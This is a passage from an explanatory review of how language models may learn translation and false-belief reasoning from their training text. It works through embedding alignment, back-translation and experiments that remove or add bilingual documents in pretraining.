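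If a model can recite the Sally–Anne test, its training text almost certainly contained the test many times. Failure to recite it is much weaker evidence that the test was absent, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Reciting the test also doesn't show how the model answers a story about other people and objects.

Newly written stories, such as Kosinski's, guard against memorisation only if the model has not seen them in training. Trott and colleagues wrote their passages for a study in 2022, when no model could have seen them, but the passages have since become public. Rivière and colleagues used the same passages in 2026 to test OLMo 2, a family of models released in late 2024, so they could no longer assume that the passages were new to the models. The passages may not have been in OLMo 2's training text, but confirming this would require searching it.

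Nobody outside the company can inspect the training text of most commercial models. Trott and colleagues argue that it is virtually impossible to detect whether test items were in a closed model's training data, and that companies often don't disclose even how much text they used. The model in their first study is no longer available, so nobody can now test it for signs of memorised stories.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo 2 models as well as the models themselves. Researchers can search that text with tools such as Infini-gram, which counts how often any phrase occurs in collections of trillions of tokens, and OLMoTrace, which finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text. Ackerman's search for phrases from his own game showed that such checks are practical. But nobody appears to have published a search of an open corpus for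 false-belief stories, or a count of the language about beliefs that a model might learn from. The exposure explanation is therefore much less well tested for theory of mind than for translation.

One reason may be that false-belief stories are hard to find automatically. A program can look for translations by first detecting a change of language, but false-belief stories have no such marker. Searching for "Sally" and "marble" would find copies of the classic test but not a forum post about a man who waited at the wrong station because nobody had told him his train had been diverted. Embeddings might help find stories with similar plots, though people would then have to read a sample, as Briakou and colleagues did with French.

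Even a good search of the training text would not test the broader exposure explanation, which is that models learn about beliefs from ordinary sentences with "thinks" and "knows". Researchers could delete every retelling of the Sally–Anne test and retrain a model without losing much other text. But deleting every passage in which somebody is wrong about something would remove much of the fiction and a good part of the conversation. The retrained model might then do badly on false-belief stories just because it had become worse at English.

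## Why predicting text could teach each ability

The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM kept most of its ability to translate after researchers removed every translation they had found in its training data. Unless it relied on translations they had missed, it must have learned from separate French and English texts. Researchers had built simpler systems that did something similar before GPT-2 existed, surprising as that may seem. Theory of mind raises a different question, which is why a program that only predicts words would gain anything by keeping track of what a character knows.

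### Two maps of the same words

Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings, as the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954. A program can use this to map a language by giving each word an embedding, or vector, so that words with similar neighbours in a large body of text get similar vectors. "Dog" and "cat" both appear near "fed" and "vet", so their vectors end up close together.

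French people also feed their cats and dogs, so a word map made only from French text should put "chien" near "chat". In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that these maps have similar shapes even for languages as different as English and Vietnamese. The directions on each map are arbitrary, so matching one map to another mainly means rotating it. Mikolov's team used 5,000 word pairs from a dictionary to find the fit. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues did this without a dictionary.

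The method is easier to follow with a dictionary first. Put the vectors of some English words into the columns of a matrix X, and the vectors of their French translations, in the same order, into Y. The task is to find the matrix W that brings the English words closest to the French ones:

W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. If W may only rotate or mirror the English map, the distances between English words stay the same, and the problem has an exact solution:

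W* = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ

This decomposition splits a matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes (Σ) and another rotation or reflection. Leaving out the stretch gives W. The word vectors in this work had 300 numbers each, but two are enough for an example.

| English | Vector | French | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | chien | (−1, 2) |
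| cat | (2, −1) | chat | (1, 2) |
| wolf | (0, 3) | loup | (−3, 0) |

Multiplying Y by the transpose of X, and then decomposing the result, gives:

```
YXᵀ = | 0  −11 |        W = UVᵀ = | 0  −1 |
      | 8    0 |                  | 1   0 |
```

The stretches are 11 and 8, and replacing both with 1 leaves W, a quarter turn anticlockwise. It moves "dog" from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), exactly where "chien" is. W can also translate words that weren't in the dictionary. If "fox" is at (1, 2), halfway between "dog" and "wolf", W moves it to (−2, 1), and the program translates it as "renard" if that is the nearest French word. With real languages the fit is never this exact, and W is the best compromise.

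### Finding the first matches

The three words above could have been matched without a dictionary. "Dog" is 2 units from "cat" and about 2.8 from "wolf", while "cat" and "wolf" are about 4.5 apart. The French words form a triangle with the same side lengths, and only one way of pairing the corners makes all the side lengths match. *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes a method that uses this kind of information by comparing how similar each word is to the other words in its own language.

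Conneau and colleagues instead trained two programs against each other. One, the discriminator, receives a vector and classifies it as either a rotated English vector or a real French one. The other adjusts the rotation W to make the discriminator misclassify vectors. While the rotation is poor, English words land where there are no French words, so the discriminator can tell the two apart. When it no longer can, the two maps should roughly coincide.

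The program then finds frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages. It uses these pairs as a dictionary to recalculate W with the formula above. Some words lie close to many others, so the program would choose them as the translation for far too many words. To correct for this, its measure of closeness subtracts each word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language.

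The table shows the share of 1,500 English test words for which the program's first choice among 200,000 words was a correct translation. The middle column gives results for a version that started with a 5,000-word dictionary.

| From English into | With a dictionary | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| French | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| German | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 51.7% | 44.0% |
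| Chinese | 42.7% | 32.5% |
| Esperanto | 29.3% | 28.2% |

The Russian and Chinese scores are lower, but they are the more surprising ones, because look-alike words can't explain them.

All these vectors came from Wikipedia, whose language editions cover many of the same subjects. When the researchers used vectors from other web text for English and Italian, accuracy fell from 66.2 to 45.1 percent. They attributed most of the difference to the text rather than to the method of making the vectors.

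### Back-translation

Replacing each word with its match gives a crude translation, which scored 14.3 BLEU from Esperanto into English. To produce better sentences, *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) combined this kind of dictionary with a language model for each language, which favours natural sentences, and a procedure called back-translation.

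Suppose a rough English-to-French system turns the real sentence "The dog is asleep" into the faulty "Le chien est dormi". The researchers then use this pair in reverse, training the French-to-English system to produce "The dog is asleep" from the faulty French. The mistakes are all in the input, and the target output is always a sentence that a person wrote. The improved French-to-English system then translates real French sentences, which produces better training pairs for the other direction, and the process repeats.

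A phrase-based system stores probable translations of short phrases in a table. Its French-to-English score rose from 17.5 BLEU to 26.2 after one round and 27.2 after four. Its Russian-to-English score rose from 8.1 to 16.6. On English and French, it did as well as another phrase-based system trained on more than 100,000 sentence pairs. Its table gave "Britain" a 72 percent probability as the translation of "Royaume-Uni" and "United Kingdom" only 1 percent. "Britain" has the right meaning, and the preference for that word presumably reflects the news articles the system learned from.

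These systems show that separate texts in two languages can contain much of the information a language model would need to translate between them. They don't show how a language model learns to translate, because next-token prediction uses neither the discriminator nor the back-translation involved in training them.

One of Lample and colleagues' experiments used a setup closer to a language model's. For a neural version of their system, they mixed the English and French text and split it into one shared set of word fragments, so that a name or number spelled the same in both languages had a single vector. This worked better than making two separate maps and rotating one onto the other, by about 3 BLEU points when translating English into French. A language model also uses one set of tokens for all its languages, and one set of parameters.

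### Distant languages and mismatched text

Conneau and colleagues had mostly tested languages that use few word endings or belong to the same family as English. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tried the same method on other languages and compared it with a simple alternative that starts from words spelled identically in both languages.

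| From English into | No dictionary | Identical words as a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

A much larger Finnish corpus, of 1.7 billion words, didn't help. Finnish has more than ten grammatical cases, so a single English noun corresponds to many Finnish forms, each with its own vector. But the method found 29.6 percent of translations from Estonian into Finnish, whose grammars are similar. The difficulty seems to come more from the difference between two languages than from either language alone.

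The kind of text also mattered. Søgaard and colleagues made English and Spanish vectors from parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents. When the English and Spanish vectors came from different sources, accuracy fell almost to zero, even though Spanish had been the easiest language. For example, "patient" appears near different words in a drug leaflet than in a debate about hospital funding.

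They also checked whether the maps have the same shape. For ten samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, they linked each word to its nearest neighbours. The pattern of links was identical in the two languages in only one sample, so the maps are only roughly alike. Across eight language pairs, the method tended to be more accurate when a looser measure showed the patterns to be more similar, with a strong correlation of about 0.89.

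The zeros probably make the problem look worse than it is. In about one run in ten, the method did roughly as well on Estonian, Finnish and Greek as on Turkish, so the vectors must have contained usable information that the contest between the two programs usually failed to find. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) reports that a different way of finding the first matches gave better results than the contest. *Density Matching for Bilingual Word Embedding* (2019) reports that another method scored higher than both columns of the table on languages with many word forms.

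The column for identical words is more relevant to language models. Names, numbers and borrowed words were enough to turn complete failure into partial success, and any large web corpus contains many of them. A language model trained without any translated sentences would still see these words in more than one language.

### Conditions for translating without pairs

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked when translation without parallel data is possible in principle. They hope someone will eventually translate the clicks of sperm whales, for which there is no dictionary and no reason to expect human grammar.

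In their example, a reader who knows no Welsh sees three sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The reader knows from English that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat small crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, which matches only "sharks" in English. "Eog" appears with "siarc", so it must mean "salmon", and "bennog" must then mean "herring".

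They turn this into a mathematical model in which each language is a network of facts about which things are related. The best-fitting translator then has, with a probability of at least 99 percent, an error of at most

C × [ log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m) ]

Here n is the number of things the known language can name, r is the number the unknown language can name, and m is the number of sentences available from the unknown language. d is the average number of facts about each thing, α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two languages agree on the facts, and C is a constant.

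More text makes the second term smaller but leaves the first unchanged, so if the two languages share too few facts, some errors may remain however much text there is. If α halves, d must be four times as large to keep the first term the same. Rich languages are easier to translate because each additional fact rules out some wrong translations. In the triangle of dog, cat and wolf, for example, swapping "dog" and "cat" failed only because they were at different distances from "wolf".

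Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a model with no grammar, in which the two languages share only what nobody would say, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will eventually turn a sensible sentence into nonsense, so it can be ruled out if there is enough text and the translator is simple compared with the language.

Human languages meet these conditions much better than whale clicks do, since their speakers live in the same world and talk about many of the same things. But the proofs concern the best possible translator, which a computer might take impossibly long to find. They don't guarantee that training a neural network on next-token prediction will find it. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe their model languages as stylised and their theory as a first step.

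### Matching the embeddings of newer models

Interest in unpaired matching revived in 2025, this time for embeddings of whole texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) converts one model's embeddings into another model's without paired examples and without access to the first model. The converted embeddings preserved enough meaning to reveal diseases mentioned in patient records and some of the content of company emails. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aims to do the same with linear transformations, which include rotations.

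Those studies match different models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) matches different languages, using language models that were each trained on only one. Rotating one model's map to line up with the other's led to the matching item in the other language 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent without the rotation. Calculating the rotation requires matched examples, as in the version with a dictionary above. The result is therefore evidence that separately trained models develop similar maps, but not that the maps can be lined up without matched examples.

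Some researchers expect this similarity to extend to models of pictures, because they think all good models converge on one representation of reality. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a version of this for models that predict embeddings instead of words, provided that their data show the same world in corresponding ways. But *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) both measure much less similarity between the representations of picture models and text models than between those of two models of the same kind. This weakens the general theory more than the case for languages, since English and French models both learn from text.

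### Balashov's local and global learning

Next-token prediction might link two languages, without a rotation or a discriminator, through two kinds of learning that Balashov proposes. In local learning, the model learns from bilingual passages. In global learning, it learns from scattered single-language documents, such as an English article about climate change and a German one about "Klimawandel".

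The model processes the German article with parameters that earlier English articles helped to set, even though it never compares the two articles. If it represents "Klimawandel" much as it represents "climate change", what it has learned in English about emissions and glaciers helps it predict the German text. Changes that make the two representations more alike therefore tend to reduce its errors. When training later includes a bilingual page on the subject, that page strengthens the link between the representations, which helps the model predict the single-language documents that follow.

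Training usually calculates each change to the parameters from a batch of many texts, so a single change can combine the effects of a bilingual page and unrelated German and English documents. Balashov compares the process to older algorithms that alternate between local estimates and an overall pattern. Conneau and colleagues' refinement similarly uses a rotation to find word pairs, then uses those pairs to improve the rotation.

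Balashov writes that linking the two contexts is the only way for the model to reduce its prediction error. This is too strong, because a large enough network could learn to predict German articles about the climate from other German articles. Sharing what it learns across languages saves space in the network and makes up for missing text, so it probably matters most for languages with little text.

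He derives several predictions from his proposal, and some would be hard to interpret even if they came true. For example, he expects models to translate stock phrases in a fixed, literal way, because they have seen the translations, but to paraphrase new metaphors. Stock phrases are also more common in single-language text, though, so a model with only one way of learning might do the same. He also expects models to translate between languages that were never paired in training, such as Gujarati and Swahili. A model could do that by going through English, using what it had learned from bilingual pages that pair each language with English.

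Balashov also predicts that larger models should lose less when translations are removed from their training text. The two small versions of PaLM fit this prediction, but he drew on that experiment in forming it. He also proposes a better test, which is to continue training an existing model on a new pair of languages, once with no translated sentences and once with only translated sentences. If the two versions failed on different kinds of sentence, that would be good evidence for two ways of learning.

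### Text by people with beliefs

Predicting text could teach a model about beliefs because people write most text, and what they write depends on what they believe and want. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but the writer apparently does. To predict what comes next, a model needs to work out what else such a person might believe, since the facts about rutabagas would help little.

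Andreas tested the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has ten statements by one author. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, with no labels showing who wrote each one or that there were different kinds of author.

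The network nevertheless learned to distinguish them. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations, identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to the average for A articles, 89 percent of what it wrote was consistent with an A author. Most individual articles were consistent even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, and the network had learned to continue each article as its type of author would.

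He also describes an earlier experiment in which a network learned to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without being given their star ratings. A single unit in the network indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy, and setting that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Both experiments concern the author of a text, whereas a false-belief story is about a character. The narrator of the story about John knows that the book is in the basket, so a model has to keep John's belief separate from the narrator's. Andreas claims that models sometimes do this. In one of his examples, Syd eats a lunch that Lou left in the office freezer, and GPT-3 continues the story by having Syd refill the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou won't notice. The continuation is good, but it is a single example, and Andreas says that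 the evidence covers only small parts of what a general model of beliefs would need.

### What a model gains by getting beliefs right

In the artificial encyclopedia, every statement depends on what the author believes, so tracking the author's beliefs always helps the network predict the text. In ordinary text the benefit is much smaller, and its size can be estimated.

Suppose that in stories like John's the next word is "box" nine times out of ten and "basket" the other time. A model that follows John's belief gives "box" a probability of 0.9. One that follows the real location of the book gives it 0.1. Their average losses, in bits, are:

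Follows the belief: 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47

Follows the location: 0.9 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 3.0

Tracking John's belief saves about 2.5 bits, which is a lot for one word. A model that gave each of the two words a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 1 bit, so the saving compared with that model is only about 0.5 bits.

But few words depend on a false belief. Nobody seems to have counted them, so suppose one token in 100,000 does. The saving of 2.5 bits then averages 0.000025 bits per token across the whole corpus. If one token in a hundred is a comma, improving the prediction of each comma by just 0.01 bits would save four times as much. Training would therefore put very little pressure on a model to learn about false beliefs, and the model would probably learn many other things first.

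Even if somebody's false belief mattered for predicting only one token in 100,000, a corpus of a trillion tokens would contain ten million examples. A large model that had already learned the easier patterns might well learn this one too.

A model may not acquire a skill even if the skill would reduce its prediction errors. Exact multiplication would help a model predict the worked multiplication problems on the web, but GPT-3 got most products of two-digit numbers wrong. The argument from prediction shows that this kind of training could reward theory of mind, but finding out whether a particular model has it requires testing that model.

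### Regularities that might do the same job

A model could also get most of this improvement in prediction without any theory of mind. In his first preprint, Kosinski considered the possibility that language contains unknown regularities that let a model solve false-belief tasks. He thought this would be remarkable in itself, because it would cast doubt on decades of research that used the same tasks to study children.

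One such regularity might be that characters look for an object where it was when they were last in the room. This rule doesn't involve beliefs, and it gives the right answer for John. It fails if Mary phones John to tell him she moved the book, so the model needs another rule for characters who are told something. It needs more rules for people who watch through a window, read a label or see into a transparent bag. With enough of these rules, the model would have something close to a general account of how people come to know things, and it would be increasingly hard to say what it lacked.

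So the difference between a set of regularities and a theory of mind may partly be how many situations the model can handle. GPT-4 was somewhere in between in 2023, since it passed most of Kosinski's controls but failed the transparent-bag story. Trott and colleagues tested more directly how much a model can learn from the statistics of language, by comparing a model's predictions with people's answers to the same stories.

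### Children and language

Research on children somewhat supports the idea that people learn about beliefs from language. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign fluently tend to pass false-belief tests considerably later than deaf children who grow up with signing parents. The two groups differ mainly in how much conversation they can follow.

In a 2003 training study, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg taught preschool children sentences in which somebody says he did one thing when he actually did another. The children also got better at false-belief tests, although the sentences were about what people said, not what they thought. The grammar may have helped, because "he said that he fed the dog" can be true even if nobody fed the dog, just as "John thinks that the book is in the box" can be true even if the book is somewhere else.

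Similar evidence comes from adults. Deaf people in Nicaragua have developed a new sign language since the late 1970s, and its first users had few signs for mental states. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that these signers, by then adults, did worse than younger ones on a false-belief test that required little language. Two years later, after learning more of these signs, they did better. The group was small, and they had probably also talked more with the younger signers during those two years, so the new signs may not explain all of the improvement.

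These findings make it more plausible that language models learn about beliefs from ordinary language, which is the wider form of the exposure explanation. But the people in these studies could also learn from watching faces, seeing where others were looking, and being wrong about things themselves. As Andreas points out, a model trained on text lacks the social and perceptual context that people use to connect words with mental states. A child learning the word "think" may already half understand what it refers to, while a model has to learn the meaning from the words around it.

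## Training models with and without bilingual text

The most direct way to find out how much translation depends on bilingual text is to train a model without any. Google's experiment with two small versions of PaLM used private text, and its search for translations missed dictionary entries and vocabulary lists. Other researchers have since run similar experiments on public text, some removing translations and others adding them and varying where they appeared.

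### Removing two percent of the text

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model learned English and one other language (German, Spanish or French) from a corpus with 60 billion tokens of web text in each language. For each language pair, one model trained on the whole corpus and another on a version without bilingual documents. A third trained on the filtered version with the parallel documents put back, and a fourth on the filtered version with the code-switched documents put back.

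The search for bilingual documents began with a quick statistical filter, which picked out the 5 percent of the corpus that seemed to mix languages. A language model then sorted these candidates. About 2 percent of the corpus was bilingual. Of that, 14 percent was parallel, 72 percent was code-switched, and 14 percent was unrelated material, such as foreign advertisements on an otherwise English page. Parallel documents made up about 0.3 percent of the corpus, a share similar to that in PaLM's training text. Among the main French–English sources, academic sites supplied about a third of the parallel documents, mostly doctoral theses with abstracts in both languages. Dictionaries and travel sites supplied 15 percent each. Much of the code-switching came from Pinterest, forums and shopping sites.

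The table shows BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt.

| Direction | Whole corpus | No bilingual documents | Parallel documents put back | Code-switched documents put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
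| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Average of the six | 22.3 | 10.3 | 21.2 | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues originally printed the last three averages as 9.8, 20.2 and 12.4, which don't match their scores for the six translation directions. In the abstract of the July 2026 conference version, they still report that BLEU fell by 56 percent and that parallel documents restored it to 91 percent of the original. The correct figures based on the six scores are 54 and 95 percent, which still support the main finding that a very small amount of translated text accounts for about half of these models' translation score.

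Putting back the code-switched documents recovered between a quarter and three-fifths of the loss in the four Spanish and French directions, an effect that the averages obscure. There were about five times as many code-switched documents as parallel ones, so each code-switched document still contributed far less than each parallel one. Shao and colleagues conclude that code-switching contributes very little, which is true of German. The difference between the languages is hard to explain. The sorting may have left more translated phrases among the Spanish and French documents. The researchers trained only one model per cell of the table, so some of the difference could also be chance.

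The models trained without bilingual documents could still translate a little. One scored 15.3 from French into English, compared with 11.5 for GPT-2, which was trained on far less French.

### Wrong language and missing detail

Shao and colleagues examined 1,000 translations from English into German. The model trained on the whole corpus wrote in German 86.6 percent of the time. The one trained without bilingual documents did so only 43.6 percent of the time and otherwise mostly repeated the English sentence. Every prompt contained five examples that switched from English to German. The second model probably failed to continue the switch because its training data contained almost no pages on which a text appears again in another language. A lack of German doesn't explain the failure, since the model was trained on billions of words of German, and neither does an unclear request, since the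 five examples showed what to do.

Its translations were also worse when they were in German, scoring 7.7 BLEU compared with 17.4 for the other model. A caption in the preprint gives 18.5 and 25.1 for the same comparison, but the lower figures fit better with the overall scores of 5.0 and 16.2.

The researchers then read 100 of the German outputs. The model without bilingual text usually kept who did what but left out when, why or to what degree. It translated "The students should receive a grant immediately" without the "immediately", and turned a hero "to his kids and his wife" into a hero to his family and his wife. It did choose a better word for "students", using "Studierende" (people at university), while the model with bilingual text used "Schüler" (usually schoolchildren). BLEU may exaggerate the loss of quality because it penalises free translations, but omissions such as the missing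 "immediately" are real errors.

### Sentences match better than words

Shao and colleagues tested whether the models represented the two languages similarly by comparing the models' activations for 3,000 sentences and their translations. For each sentence, they found the sentence in the other language with the most similar activations and counted how often it was the correct translation. They did the same for 2,000 word pairs from the dictionary that Conneau and colleagues had used to test their word maps.

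| Layer | Sentences, whole corpus | Sentences, no bilingual documents | Words, whole corpus | Words, no bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

In the middle of the network, the model trained without bilingual documents matched 92.5 percent of the sentences, whereas random choice would match about one in 3,000. This is good evidence for Balashov's global learning.

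A model with fairly rough representations could pass this test, though. If only one of the 3,000 sentences is about a strike at a German airport, the model can identify it by its subject alone, and names and numbers also help. Translation requires the right word at every step, so a model that represents "kids" and "Familie" almost alike can match the sentence about the hero and still translate it wrongly.

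Bilingual documents made much less difference to other tasks. Accuracy fell from 30.4 to 27.5 percent on a test with the passage in one language and the question and answer in another. It rose from 21.7 to 23.2 percent on a similar test where only the question was in the other language. Scores for reasoning and general understanding changed little on average, and Shao and colleagues conclude that these abilities can carry over between languages without bilingual text.

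The reasoning tests are weak support for that. Most of them use only one language, and a model trained on 60 billion tokens of German doesn't need English to answer a question in German. Several scores were also close to chance. On German science questions with four options, the models got 22.9 to 25.2 percent right, and scores that low have little room to fall. The question-answering results are better evidence because the models had to connect two languages.

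### Translated words outside translated sentences

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding on code-switching. In *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that fragments of bilingual text can help a model learn to translate about as much as whole translated sentences do.

They sorted bilingual passages in English and Chinese web text into three groups. In "sentence alignment", a sentence appears near its translation. In "word alignment", only some words appear near their translations, such as when an English article names the *Beijing News* and adds the newspaper's Chinese name in brackets. The third group is code-switching, such as English headlines with "previous article" and "next article" links in Chinese.

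The two studies use different terms, but in both, text with translations helped more than text that merely mixed languages. The helpful fragments in Fu and colleagues' experiment contain translations. Shao and colleagues exclude translated content from code-switching and count dictionaries as parallel text.

Fu and colleagues couldn't afford to train large models from scratch, so they continued training BLOOM, a public model already trained on 45 human languages. They trained it on text from one group at a time and compared the result with further training on the same amount of randomly chosen text. The table gives COMET scores for the smaller version of BLOOM, which has 560 million parameters, with five examples in the prompt.

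| Further training text | Chinese to English | Same amount of random text | English to Chinese | Same amount of random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence alignment | 61.6 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 63.7 |
| Word alignment | 60.8 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| Code-switching | 59.2 | 58.0 | 69.4 | 69.3 |

Word alignment gave the best score into Chinese, but that model also had more text, since Fu and colleagues had collected about 1.16 million word-aligned sequences and 356,000 sentence-aligned ones. Sentence alignment gave a larger gain over random text than word alignment did in both directions. Word alignment may still contribute as much to a model overall because it is so common. In the corpus the researchers searched, documents with word alignment outnumbered those with sentence alignment by about twelve to one.

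The version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters changed much less. It scored 80.3 when translating into Chinese before the further training and between 79.5 and 80.2 afterward. It could already translate reasonably well, so this experiment shows little about how it learned to do so.

Fu and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on text with almost no bilingual content. They deleted every English letter from the Chinese text and every Chinese character from the English text. None of the small models they trained from scratch produced readable translations, so the researchers measured how well they predicted a correct one. Their measure was perplexity:

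perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x))

Here x is the original sentence, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of a reference translation, and a lower value means that the model assigns the translation a higher probability. Fu and colleagues report that training on the purified text produced a slight sign of translation ability. They attribute it to digits and symbols that occur in both languages, and to the parameters the two languages share. An effect this small might come from little more than copying, since if a Chinese sentence contains "2013", its English translation probably does too.

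### Translations beside their originals, or far apart

If a model can link two languages just by reading the same content in both, it shouldn't matter much whether a translation appears right next to the original. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, tested this with English, Indonesian and Chinese. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on up to 167 billion tokens of mostly English text and mixed in about 4.5 billion tokens of translated sentences. In one condition, each sentence appeared next to its translation. In another, the researchers shuffled the English sentences so that each Indonesian or Chinese sentence came before a random English one.

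The table gives BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt. For each condition, Qorib and colleagues chose the training checkpoint with the best translation score on separate sentences.

| Added text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the Indonesian and Chinese sentences | 2.5 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
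| Shuffled translations | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Adjacent translations, throughout training | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |
| Adjacent translations, at the start | 25.4 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Adjacent translations, at the end | 41.5 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 15.2 |

The shuffled condition used exactly the same text as the condition that placed sentences next to their translations throughout. Pairing them this way raised the score for translating English into Indonesian almost tenfold. Without this pairing, the model learned to translate somewhat from Indonesian into English and hardly at all in the other directions.

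Huang, Lu and colleagues show in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (October 2026) that a model can learn to translate better without adjacent translations if it is trained on enough text. They used a large collection of English web pages and their machine translations into French. They trained one 1.3-billion-parameter model in the standard way, so a page and its translation would normally appear at unrelated points in training. After 200 billion tokens, this model reached 22.4 BLEU, averaged over both translation directions.

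This model was trained on far more French than Qorib and colleagues' model was on Indonesian. The two halves of its corpus also had the same content, which should make matching easier, given Søgaard and colleagues' failures with mismatched texts. Ordinary French and English web pages are less alike than a page and its translation, so a model trained on them might need even more text. Some bilingual pages may also have remained in the collection, since Huang and colleagues weren't trying to remove every translation.

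### When the pairs come, and in which direction

When Qorib and colleagues put translations at the start of training, the model completely lost its ability to translate once the pairs ran out. The table's scores for this condition come from an earlier checkpoint. The researchers put the pairs first because they might link the languages and so help the model learn more from any bilingual text that came later. Balashov also expects this kind of mutual reinforcement.

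This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. It doesn't show that early links are useless, because only 0.12 percent of the later text was Chinese and 0.19 percent Indonesian, so the model got little further training in either language. A corpus that was half Chinese might have preserved much more.

Putting the translation pairs at the end of training gave the best results, especially when the researchers trained a separate model for each direction. The model whose pairs all went from English into Indonesian scored 44.2 in that direction without examples in the prompt, about the same as a similarly sized version of NLLB, Meta's dedicated translation system. But from Indonesian into English it scored 0.07, compared with 1.5 for the model without added translations. Its output in that direction was mostly nonsense, and examples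 in the prompt didn't help.

If the pairs had taught the model that an English sentence and its Indonesian translation share a meaning, it should have been able to use some of that knowledge to translate in the reverse direction. Qorib and colleagues relate the failure to the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". The model might also have failed partly because it didn't produce the right kind of output. The last stage of training contained only one task, and the model may have become unable to do anything else when given a similar prompt.

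Huang and colleagues found clearer evidence that a model can learn to translate and still get a low BLEU score. Besides their standard model, they trained one on each page together with its translation, and switched others from one arrangement to the other for the last 20 billion tokens. The table shows BLEU scores averaged over both translation directions.

| Languages and training length | Separate pages | Paired pages | Paired, then separate | Separate, then paired |
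|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, 80 billion tokens | 17.8 | 0.2 | 29.5 | 20.2 |
| French, 120 billion tokens | 19.3 | 14.2 | 34.0 | 22.3 |
| French, 180 billion tokens | 22.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 33.3 |
| Swahili, 120 billion tokens | 9.1 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 1.5 |

It seems implausible that training a model on pages beside their translations would make it translate worse than training it on the same pages separately, so Huang and colleagues measured more directly whether the models could use a translation. They gave each model the first three sentences of an English news article, followed by the article's French version, and recorded how well it predicted French sentences four to eight. They then repeated this with all eight English sentences. To account for the effect of longer text alone, they subtracted the effect of extending an unrelated English article. They also ran the test with the languages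 reversed.

After 120 billion tokens, the extra sentences reduced the loss of the separate-pages model by 0.72 to 0.87 nats per token, depending on the direction. (A nat is like a bit, but with natural logarithms.) This made the right token a little over twice as probable on average, even though the model had not trained on deliberately paired pages. For the models that had trained on pairs at some stage, including the paired model with the poor BLEU score, the reduction was 1.00 to 1.32 nats, making the right token about three to four times as probable.

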